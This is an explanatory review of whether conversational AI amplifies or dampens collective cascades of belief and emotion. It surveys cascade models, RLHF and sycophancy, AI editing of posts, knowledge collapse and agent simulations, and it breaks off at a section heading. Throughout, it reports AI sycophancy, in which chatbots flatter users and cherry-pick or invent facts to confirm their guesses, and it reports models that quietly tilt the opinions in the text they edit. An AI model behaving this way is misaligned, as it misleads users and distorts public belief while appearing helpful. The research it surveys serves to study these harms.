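# Whether conversational AI amplifies or dampens collective cascades of emotion and belief

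## What a cascade is and where a chatbot enters it

A cascade occurs when people adopt a belief, mood or action largely because others did so before them. Examples include bank runs, diet crazes and panics over rumours of poisoned food. Such reactions can now pass through chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer in ordinary language. People ask them what to make of the news, have them word angry emails and call on them to settle arguments in public. A chatbot amplifies a cascade if it makes the cascade larger, faster or more extreme than it would otherwise have been, and dampens it if it makes it smaller, slower or less extreme. Commentators disagree about which effect to expect, partly because they use the same words for different things.

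### How beliefs and moods spread

Strangers choose one at a time between two neighbouring restaurants, one better than the other. Each has a private hint about which is better, such as a half-remembered review, and can see where earlier arrivals sat but not why. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through a choice of this form with three people. Ann follows her hint. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her choice. If his own agrees, he joins her, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he follows his own. If both go left, Carol can infer two hints for the left-hand restaurant. These outweigh hers even if it favours the right-hand one, so she goes left whatever her hint was, and her choice gives later arrivals no information about it. Dan, who comes next, therefore faces the same problem as Carol, and he and everyone after him go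 left because of the first two hints.

Economists say a person is in an information cascade when her best choice no longer depends on what she privately knows. Suppose people in a line choose between two restaurants one at a time, each with a private hint about which is better and a view of the earlier choices. Each person chooses sensibly, yet the group uses almost none of what its members know. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when the hints are close to worthless, the chance that no cascade has begun by the 20th person is below 0.1 percent, and that on average fewer than four people act on their own information. If each hint is right 70 percent of the time, the same model gives about a 16 percent chance that the crowd settles on the worse restaurant, however long the line. If people could see one another's hints as well as their choices, that chance would shrink towards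 zero as the line grew.

In this model, people in a cascade are close to indifferent between the options, so a small piece of public news can break a long-standing cascade, and a chatbot might supply such news. But the model also assumes that the hints are independent. If Ann and Bob both got their hints from the same chatbot, Carol counts one hint twice.

Moods can spread without any inference. Someone arrives at the office visibly tense, and an hour later colleagues who have no idea why are snapping at each other. Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson (2013) describe this process in *Emotional Contagion as a Precursor to Collective Emotions*. People automatically mimic the faces, voices and postures around them, their own expressions affect what they feel, and they catch a weak version of the other person's emotion. In one experiment, Hatfield's team told participants that a telephone company was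 testing its equipment and asked them to copy recorded sounds into a receiver. Some copied laughter, others sobbing or low growls, and their moods shifted to match the sounds.

Hatfield and colleagues say nobody knows whether the same process drives collective panics, though they call it natural to assume that it does. The process also depends on faces, voices and posture. A chatbot that communicates in text has none of these, so it can pass on a mood only through words. Older theories, going back to Adam Smith, held that people catch emotions by reasoning and imagination, and those may fit a text conversation better.

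Either kind of spread can become a feedback loop, in which an output feeds into later outputs. The tense colleague makes others tense, then takes their tension as confirmation that something is wrong.

### What "amplify" can mean

Suppose a rumour goes round that a local bank is in trouble. An AI system could amplify it in four ways:

- More people come to believe it, say 10,000 where it would have been 1,000.
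- The same 1,000 believe it, but within a day and not a week.
- The number and the pace stay the same, but "the bank has some bad loans" hardens into "the bank will fail tonight".
- Everyone in town, believers and sceptics alike, becomes somewhat more worried than before.

The last of these, a shift of everyone in one direction, is the easiest to miss because it can happen while disagreement falls. Suppose five neighbours guess how many days the roadworks outside will last. They guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the true figure is 30, so their average is exactly right despite the wide range. Each then asks the same chatbot, which relies on an outdated schedule and answers 60. Each moves halfway towards that answer, so the guesses become 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The range has halved, but the average guess is now 15 days too high, and the average individual error has risen from 12 days to 15.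 A sixth neighbour who asks around hears five similar figures and may well mistake them for independent estimates.

A shared bias is a push that one AI system gives to many users at once. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) point out in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that most users of language models rely on very few products, so one update could move beliefs in a single direction across a population. Television offers a precedent. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, recalls that in the mid-1960s 90 percent of the American sets in use at the dinner hour were tuned to one of three network newscasts. Viewers shared a slanted picture of the world. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses.

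"Polarization" is similarly ambiguous. Opinion extremity is how far a person's stated position lies from the midpoint of the scale. The partisan gap is the difference between the average opinions of two political camps. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing camp relative to one's own, which survey researchers usually measure with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. These measures do not always change together. For example, if everyone in one camp is at 30 on a policy scale from 0 to 100 and everyone in an equally large camp is at 70, the gap is 40 and the average extremity is 20. If the camps then move up to 70 and 90 respectively, the gap halves to 20 but the average extremity rises to 30. A voter who rates her own party at 80 degrees and the other at 20 may keep those ratings even after the parties come to agree on the policy.

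### Sycophancy and personalization

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or balance, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or something illegal.

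The usual explanation lies in training. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, fit a "reward model" that predicts those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this does (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the idealized case the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

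$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. Training multiplies the odds of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 20 of every 100 answers, and that the factor is 1.5 for endorsements and 1 for corrections. After training, endorsements make up 30 out of 110, or 27 percent. Doubling $\beta$ raises the factor for endorsements to 2.25 and their share to 36 percent. A model that had endorsed the claim once in a thousand answers would barely change. So optimization strengthens a bias towards agreement that is already in the reward, and it raises the share of endorsements most where the model was unsure to begin with.

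*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers from three large collections of human ratings and found that raters' preference for agreeable answers was modest overall. In the collection with the strongest preference, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In the weakest, the figures were almost equal. Much of the preference also appeared where the user had a point. The results differed between groups of raters when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare rival answers, favoured the more validating answer by 23 percentage points. Annotators recruited in five countries for a project to capture diverse values slightly penalized it. Training on approval can therefore teach a model to flatter,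 but much depends on whose approval the developer collects and how. OpenAI ran into this problem with a ChatGPT update in April 2025, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI says it believes the changes in that update, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Personalization adds a second source of agreement by using a person's profile, stored memory or earlier messages to shape the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph description of an invented user before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else changed little. Guingrich and colleagues describe how personalization can create a loop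 in which a model with memory gives answers that favour what the user has said before, the user pays most attention to whatever confirms it, and the next exchange starts from there.

### The positions a chatbot can occupy

People usually compare chatbots with the algorithms that rank social media feeds. Those algorithms set the order in which users see what other people wrote, and since Facebook moved away from chronological order in 2009, platforms have mostly ranked by engagement. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, argue that such ranking favours moral outrage and encourages more of it, because people post more outrage when it earns likes. A chatbot, by contrast, writes new text, and its effect on a cascade depends on where in the chain that text appears.

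A chatbot used as a private adviser answers one person, and nobody else sees the exchange. Guingrich and colleagues imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks where to buy groceries, is told "Waitrose", an upmarket chain, and over the following months comes to look and feel like a Waitrose sort of person. A social media feed would have shown her other shoppers' posts, but the chatbot gives her a single answer that draws on other people's knowledge indirectly. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into incomplete but useful summaries. These answers can still inform people well. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that, in Britain, asking a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the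 internet themselves.

A writing assistant helps shape the messages a person sends. In another of Guingrich and colleagues' examples, a user wants help raising a problem with a partner, and the chatbot suggests wording but also calls the partner inconsiderate. The user then starts an argument based on that remark. A ranking algorithm can promote an angry message only after it has been written, but a writing assistant can make the message angrier or calmer before anyone else reads it.

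A chatbot can summarize or explain posts, as when someone faced with 400 replies to a news story asks it for the gist. Ranking would show the reader ten of those replies in their original wording, but a summary replaces them with a line such as "most people are furious." In the restaurant example, Carol would read a report of Ann's and Bob's choices instead of watching them choose, and a mistake in the report would reach everyone who relied on it.

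In a public thread, the chatbot's answer is a post. Matthews describes how, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, in front of people who plainly wanted a different answer. Such a reply can reach thousands of readers at once, and the ranking algorithm may promote or demote it like any other post.

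The crowd can also consist of chatbots. When many AI agents (language models that operate accounts and act without step-by-step instructions) read and answer one another, a cascade can start and finish before any person joins in. Unlike a ranking algorithm, which can only reorder what a crowd posts, agents add members to the crowd. Agents built on the same model may also share the same errors.

### Two expectations, and how to test them

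Matthews expects chatbots to bring people's sense of reality closer together because a chatbot, unlike a feed, behaves in much the same way for everyone until the user gives it context. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), calls language models a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* offers survey-based evidence for a similar view. Brady and Finkel argue that commercial pressure will instead produce chatbots that validate each user's grievances, because advertising pays for attention and people come back to what flatters them. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* extends the worry to personalization, with a bespoke AI standing between each person and the rest of the internet.

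Much of this dispute is about how much context it takes to shift a chatbot's answer towards the user. Matthews admits that sycophancy is the strongest reason for doubt, but supposes that it becomes dangerous for a minority of users, after very long conversations. The results of Bhattacharjee and colleagues only partly fit this view. A single paragraph about the user was enough to raise inappropriate agreement, and a long, unrelated technical conversation afterwards weakened the effect. But their users were synthetic, and with an average rise of 7 points, a model could still give most people the same answer. Both camps may well also be right about different subjects, with the same chatbot correcting a user about vaccines and taking her side in a quarrel with her sister.

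A study's answer depends on which part of the chain it observes. An experiment that randomly assigns people to talk with a chatbot can establish how the conversation changed their opinions, but researchers rarely observe participants passing those opinions on. With conversation logs, researchers can study real users, including those in serious trouble, but can't tell what those users would have believed without the chatbot. Models and simulations let each person influence the next, but they rely on assumptions about how people react. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* argues that some harms appear only in the aggregate, as when a million submissions, each acceptable on its own, overwhelm a government agency.

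Small changes in persuasiveness can greatly change the size of a cascade because they compound. If each new believer of a rumour convinces 0.9 further people on average, one initial believer leads to about 10 believers in all. At 0.95, the total is about 20. That small increase in persuasiveness doubles the cascade, but an experiment on a few hundred individuals could easily miss it.

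## Mathematical models of belief spread with an AI in the loop

Researchers can use a mathematical model to compare how the same rumour spreads through the same crowd with and without a chatbot, over any number of rounds. They must first decide how people in the model react to one another and how far they trust the chatbot, and those assumptions usually determine the result.

### One adviser for the whole crowd

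In 1992, Banerjee published one model of information cascades, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another. In Banerjee's model, as Bikhchandani and colleagues summarize it in their survey, people choose a point on a line and earn something only if they choose exactly the right one. Some have no information, while others have a tip that is either perfect or worthless and can't tell which. Choosing a point close to that of someone who may have a perfect tip makes no sense, because a near miss earns nothing, so a whole crowd can copy the same wrong choice.

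The other version is the restaurant line. Let each private hint be right two times in three, and let anyone who is torn toss a coin. Ann picks the better restaurant with probability 2/3. If she does, Bob joins her whenever his hint agrees and half the time when it doesn't, which makes 5/6. Both therefore choose well with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. By the same reasoning both choose badly with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they split, their choices cancel out, and Carol starts afresh as if she were Ann. A good cascade is thus two and a half times as likely as a bad one, and the group settles on the right answer with probability 5/7, or 71.4 percent. One person acting alone would manage 66.7 percent, so a line of thousands adds less than five points. (If Bob followed his own hint when torn, the figure would be 80 percent, because Carol would learn more from his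 choice.)

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a crowd in which everyone sees the same AI's label marking a news story as probably true or false. Each user also has her own private impression and sees the judgments of earlier users. If the AI is at least as accurate as a single user's impression, the cascade starts with the first user, who follows the label whatever she privately thinks, and the crowd's verdict is the same as the AI's. If the AI is less accurate than that, early users still act on their own impressions, and the crowd keeps learning for a while.

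With impressions that are right two times in three and an AI that is right with probability $a$, their model gives the crowd a probability of

$$\frac{4+2a}{7}\ \text{ if } a<\tfrac23, \qquad a\ \text{ if } a\ge\tfrac23$$

of settling on the right answer.

| Accuracy of the shared AI | Chance that the crowd ends up right |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 71.4% |
| 60% | 74.3% |
| 66% | 76.0% |
| 70% | 70.0% |
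| 80% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 90.0% |

An AI that is right 70 percent of the time is more accurate than every individual in the crowd, yet it leaves the crowd worse off than having no AI. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same effect in their survey for any public announcement that is slightly better than what people privately know. They also mention that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority so that the juniors spoke before they knew what the most respected judge thought. The equivalent here would be to collect some users' judgments before showing anyone the label.

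A very accurate AI makes the crowd more likely to be right, but users' agreement with it adds no evidence. In this model, a label that is right 90 percent of the time carries as much evidence as 3.2 private impressions (the ratio of the log-odds, ln 9 / ln 2). That remains true after a thousand users agree with it, so an observer who treats them as a thousand independent judgments will greatly overestimate the evidence. The AI's rare mistakes are also harder to undo. One contrary piece of public news, as strong as a private impression, is enough to break the ordinary cascade among Ann, Bob and Carol, while breaking the cascade started by the 90 percent label takes three.

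These models assume that people know how accurate the AI is and weigh its signal correctly. Lu and colleagues tested this assumption against an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average participant gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much as the judgments of three to six other people. Most participants trusted the AI too little for its signal alone to start a cascade, while a minority trusted it enough to follow it immediately. The drop between 66 and 70 percent would therefore probably be less abrupt in a real crowd. In the team's simulations, trusting a weak AI too much did more damage than trusting a strong one too little, and showing different users different AI signals kept the crowd better informed. Competition between chatbots might do the same if their mistakes differ.

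An AI adviser can also influence a sequence of choices without telling anyone a falsehood. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models an AI operator who controls how precise each person's private signal is, for example by tailoring a restaurant review more or less carefully. The operator knows no more than the public does, and everyone can see how precise the signals are. An operator who takes kickbacks from the restaurant will sometimes pay to make the reviews less precise. Suppose the public thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the restaurant is good. A customer whose review is right 67 percent of the time stays away if the review is negative. If the review is right only 55 percent of the time, she goes in whatever it says, and so does everyone after her for as long as the reviews stay that imprecise. An operator who wants customers to choose well would pay for more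 precise reviews instead, so control over precision can raise or lower welfare.

### Tipping a rumour above or below one

The restaurant line example leaves out how many people each believer reaches. Modellers measure this with the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of further people to whom each new believer passes a belief. A cascade can grow without limit if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

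To take an example with made-up numbers, suppose each person passes a rumour on to 1.2 others on average. Half of the people who hear it ask a chatbot about it, and the answer halves the number they pass it on to, from 1.2 to 0.6. The average over everyone falls to 0.9, so the rumour dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 people, counting the first. If the chatbot's answer instead raises the number by a quarter, those who ask pass the rumour on to 1.5 people each, and the average over everyone rises to 1.35. In the tenth round of retelling, a single first believer leads on average to about 6 new believers at 1.2, 20 at 1.35, and one-third of a person at 0.9.

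A chatbot can stop a rumour from growing without being very persuasive. Suppose everyone passes the rumour to an average of 1.2 others, and half of them consult a chatbot. If those who consult it then share the rumour one-third less, the average falls to exactly 1. Who consults the chatbot matters more than how persuasive it is. Suppose instead that the half who consult it would pass the rumour to only 0.4 people each and the other half to 2, which also averages 1.2. Even if the chatbot halves the first figure, the average falls only to 1.1 and the rumour keeps growing. A chatbot that mostly reaches people who share little can therefore change many minds while hardly slowing a cascade.

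### An editor between speaker and listener

Chatbots also rewrite what people say to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models from five families human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the tweets while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All nine models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in consistent directions, with a few exceptions on particular topics. For example, the models tended to shift texts in favour of gun control and against atheism.

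Google's Gemma 3, which the team examined most closely, pushed tweets towards "in favour" on every topic in the Twitter collection except atheism. Because those topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, as well as abortion, climate change and feminism, part of the tilt may reflect upbeat wording rather than ideology. The views a model expressed when asked were only a moderate predictor of its edits (correlation 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion but edited tweets in the opposite direction.

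To see what such edits do to a whole network, the team adapted Friedkin and Johnsen's model, a standard one in mathematical sociology. In each round, person $i$ forms a new opinion by mixing the one she started with and the ones she reads:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f\big(x_j(t)\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is her stubbornness, the weight she keeps on her starting opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is the share of her attention that goes to person $j$. The function $f$ is what the AI does to $j$'s words on the way. Without an AI, $f(x)=x$. In the simplest version with one,

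$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)v,$$

so that a fraction $m$ of the writer's opinion survives and the rest gives way to $v$, the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

Edit everybody's starting opinion once, and the average moves by $(1-m)(v-\bar{x}(0))$, where $\bar{x}(0)$ is the starting average. This is the one-off bias. If people are equally stubborn and each receives as much attention as she gives, the long-run shift in average opinion equals

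$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off bias}.$$

In one example, a population starts at an average opinion of 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 0.2, and the AI keeps 80 percent of the writer's opinion and pulls towards 0.7. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.8/0.36, or about 2.2, so the average eventually shifts by 0.089. It rises to 0.532 after one round, then 0.552, then 0.566, and eventually settles at 0.589. The shift grows because people respond each round to posts that the AI has already shifted, and the AI then shifts their responses again. Greater stubbornness weakens this feedback. At a stubbornness of 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.59, so the eventual shift is smaller than the one-off bias.

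The same AI brings people closer together. Its editing moves a writer at 0.3 to 0.38 and leaves one at 0.7 unchanged, so the distance between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. The effect lasts if people mostly listen to their own side. If two equal camps start at 0.3 and 0.7 in the model above, and everyone gives 90 percent of their attention to their own camp, the camps settle at about 0.39 and 0.61 without the AI and about 0.51 and 0.67 with it. The AI therefore narrows the final gap by about a quarter, and the camp that began firmly against the proposal ends up marginally in favour of it.

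This narrowing follows from the assumption that $m$ is below 1. The paper opens with an imagined example of the opposite effect, in which an "Improve my post" button turns a mild post about AI in schools into a rallying cry. An editor that made opponents more emphatic too would have a slope above 1 and push the camps further apart. The only way to tell which kind of editor a given product is would be to measure its edits.

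The team also ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, replacing the straight-line formula with the edits they had measured from Gemma. With 60 percent of users letting the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest where opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. A high multiple can still mean a small shift, because the formula's multiplier is greatest when the AI edits very lightly and so adds little bias. In the simulation, users also accept every edit for 100 rounds, and readers never discount a post for sounding machine-polished. The same team's audit of a deployed product, X's "Explain this post" feature, also found a lean.

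In that model the AI's position never changes, but a chatbot whose maker keeps retraining it on what people write would drift with its users. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study such a system in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, each person starts with an independent piece of information, then repeatedly averages their contacts' opinions with the output of an AI. That output is itself an average of what people currently believe. The question is whether the final consensus is closer to the average of all the original information than it would have been without the AI.

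Conversation alone distorts that average. If a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and contacts within a group are four times as likely as contacts across groups, the majority's information gets three-quarters of the weight instead of its fair share of two-thirds. An AI that follows current opinion closely picks up this distortion and feeds it back. Giving the minority more weight than the majority in the training data does not reliably correct this. In the model, it can help when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when segregation is low, and when segregation is high the two groups talk too little to limit the AI's influence.

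The main theorem in Acemoglu and colleagues' paper concerns segregated populations in which nobody knows exactly how segregated people are or how much each group relies on the AI. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves the consensus across all those possibilities. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. This is a strict standard, since a fast-updating AI could fail it and still help a particular community. Smaller systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, improve learning on every topic, assuming each system draws on the right people and has most influence among them.

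### Why agreement can mislead a rational person

A sycophantic chatbot reinforces what each user already believes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study how this affects a rational user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability but treats the chatbot's examples as a fair sample of the world.

Suppose 100 people have the same ailing houseplant. Each thinks overwatering and lack of light are equally likely causes, and the real cause is overwatering. Evidence normally points to the real cause 80 percent of the time. An unbiased chatbot gives 80 people evidence for overwatering and 20 evidence for lack of light, which raises their average confidence in the truth from 50 to 68 percent. A sycophantic chatbot first asks each person for a guess, then produces the evidence one would expect if that guess were correct. Fifty people guess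 each way. Forty of those who guess overwatering and ten of those who guess lack of light get evidence for overwatering, and the other fifty people get evidence for lack of light. Everyone is now 80 percent sure of one cause or the other, but average confidence in the truth is still 50 percent because the real cause had no influence on the evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that this average stays the same for any set of hypotheses and any number of rounds, while each individual tends to grow surer.

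An experiment with 557 people tested the idea using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were in it, and received another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

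| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm. A fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, had a discovery rate of 11.8 percent, so the choice of examples may matter more than the compliments. The contrast between random and default sequences is large and clear, but the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. More people in the random group also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 percent, against 1.8 percent in the confirming group), which makes that group's large fall in confidence harder to interpret. Participants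 also had little at stake, since the task was a number puzzle.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models one user in a much longer conversation. "Delusional spiraling" is the paper's term for growing confidence in a false belief during the conversation. In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. Some of the time it reports or invents whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user assumes every report is an honest random pick.

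The team, from MIT and the University of Washington, simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Very few did with an impartial chatbot, but the rate was significantly higher when one answer in ten was sycophantic and reached one-half when all were. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm at every level.

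Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything helped but did not solve the problem, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to show. When the user voices the false opinion, each of the chatbot's two facts has a 40 percent chance of supporting it. A fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore show her a supporting fact 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the time, but she thinks she is seeing a fair sample, which would support her only 40 percent of the time. With five facts to choose from, the chatbot could support her 92 percent of the time, and a chatbot that can search the web has far more than five.

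A user who was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who tried to estimate how sycophantic it was, also formed false beliefs far less often. Moderate sycophancy put her most at risk, because she soon noticed when a chatbot agreed with everything. A chatbot that cherry-picked true facts misled her more often than one that made facts up, because cherry-picking is harder to detect.

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time. That is probably too high for this purpose, because Batista and Griffiths report from the same study that models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7 percent of cases. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model also has no other source of evidence for 100 rounds. A sceptical friend or some outside reading would bring in facts that the chatbot hadn't selected, so the result applies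 best to people who talk to little besides the chatbot.

Unlike a shared bias, sycophancy can leave a population's average unchanged. The houseplant owners became more extreme in both directions while their average stayed the same, so a researcher who measured only the average would have missed the effect.

### When people stop finding things out

In the models so far, everyone gets private information without effort. In practice, people have to read, ask around and try things, and they may stop if a chatbot gives them a good answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the consequences.

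A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns something about that patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to what medicine knows in general. She needs both kinds of knowledge to treat the next patient. The AI in the model supplies advice about the particular patient, so she has less reason to puzzle. Each doctor gains from the advice, but the common stock receives less. If $X_t$ is the precision of general knowledge at time $t$, then

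$$X_{t+1} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + cIe_t}\right]^{-1},$$

where $e_t$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $c$ is how much their effort teaches the community, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast the world changes. With no effort, uncertainty grows by $\Sigma^2$ every period. Less general knowledge also makes effort less rewarding, which reduces effort further.

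Whether knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which halving the reward cuts effort to one-sixteenth. Below that, a more accurate AI shrinks the stock of knowledge but doesn't create a trap from which it can't recover. Above it, knowledge can disappear completely, and always does once the AI is accurate enough. Better pooling of people's discoveries increases the stock of knowledge and always raises welfare.

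The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the policy that follows from the model as a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild public knowledge, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The cap would be hard to set because, in the model, the best level of precision can be close to the level that causes collapse. It is more than 80 percent of the way there when many people pool their knowledge and the elasticity is above 4.

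*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse depends on this strong response, a condition that summaries often omit. Collapse depends just as much on the basic model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. The paper's own example of AI helping scientists design proteins shows that this assumption doesn't always hold, and in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can replace, as signs that people contribute less once they have a chatbot. Those declines are consistent with the first step of the argument, but they don't establish that the elasticity is anywhere near 4.

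## Simulated societies and populations of AI agents

In the mathematical models, a formula determines how much a person's opinion changes after she reads a post. In an agent-based simulation built on language models, a language model plays that person, reads the post and writes down what she now thinks. Some researchers use the agents as stand-ins for people, and their results are only as reliable as the agents' resemblance to people. Others study the agents themselves, because companies now use language models in groups whose members read one another's output, and a cascade in such a group matters whether or not people would behave the same way.

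### From numerical rules to agents that read and write

A modeller who writes a numerical rule, such as averaging the neighbours' opinions, knows exactly how strongly the simulated people influence one another. A simulation with language models replaces the rule with a prompt. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) give the model a persona, a short profile with details such as age, religion, education and politics. They then ask how far this person agrees with a statement, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. The model answers with a rating on a five-point scale and a brief explanation. The person then meets a contact from her network, and each one's answer goes into the other's memory. The next round's prompt includes that memory, and the model answers again. Each simulated person goes through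 seven rounds of discussion and remembers her last four encounters.

Agents that run on language models can respond to reasons, unlike the numerical agents in older simulations, but nobody has specified how much weight they give to one another, and that weight differs between models. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part of it has been replaced. Half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. When the agents ran on Meta's small model Llama 3.2 3B and often met the other camp, most drifted to some form of agreement within 20 rounds. When they ran on Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, their opinions had hardly changed after 100 rounds, though they started to shift once the prompt told the agents how opinion was distributed among their neighbours.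 Changing the model or adding to the prompt therefore altered how opinions moved, as changing the equation does in an older simulation.

### A chatbot in simulated discussion groups

Grisold and Schneider studied how a group's opinions change when its members also consult a chatbot. Language models played both the people and the chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral, and gave it either the user's profile, her last answer or no information about her. They tested every combination of these options, along with a chatbot that had no instruction about its stance and groups without a chatbot. They used 50 controversial statements and three models, from Mistral, Google and Alibaba. Some simulated people talked only to three others very like themselves, and the rest belonged to mixed groups of seven. The paper reports 50,000 group discussions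 in total, although the factors it lists multiply to 50,000 for each model.

Influence is measured as the absolute difference between a group's average final rating with the chatbot and without it. In mixed groups, a neutral chatbot that knew nothing about the user made a difference of 0.069 points. For a chatbot that disagreed, the difference was 0.123 when it knew nothing about the user, 0.098 when it knew only the user's last answer, and 0.211, about 5 percent of the length of the scale, when it knew the user's profile. The profile also increased the effect of a chatbot that agreed, though by less. Grisold and Schneider suggest that a person who already holds the most extreme rating can't move further when the chatbot agrees with her. With a neutral chatbot, the profile made no meaningful difference.

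A neutral chatbot had more effect among like-minded people, where its figure rose from 0.069 to 0.123. The figure for disagreement without personalization barely rose, from 0.123 to 0.128. Grisold and Schneider attribute the neutral chatbot's greater effect to like-minded people pushing one another towards extremes and the chatbot pulling them back. They suggest that regulators could require chatbots to be neutral, but note that this might also reduce the diversity of views.

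That explanation is plausible, but the measure can't confirm it. It ignores the sign of the change, so it is the same whether the chatbot moved the group towards the middle or away from it, as Grisold and Schneider acknowledge. Chance differences between runs also push it above zero, so some of the 0.069 may be noise. The three models gave broadly similar results for which settings had the most influence (correlations of 0.65 to 0.96), but much less similar results for which statements moved (0.30 to 0.38). The simulation is therefore better evidence about kinds of chatbot than about any particular debate.

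### Music Lab, with people and then with agents

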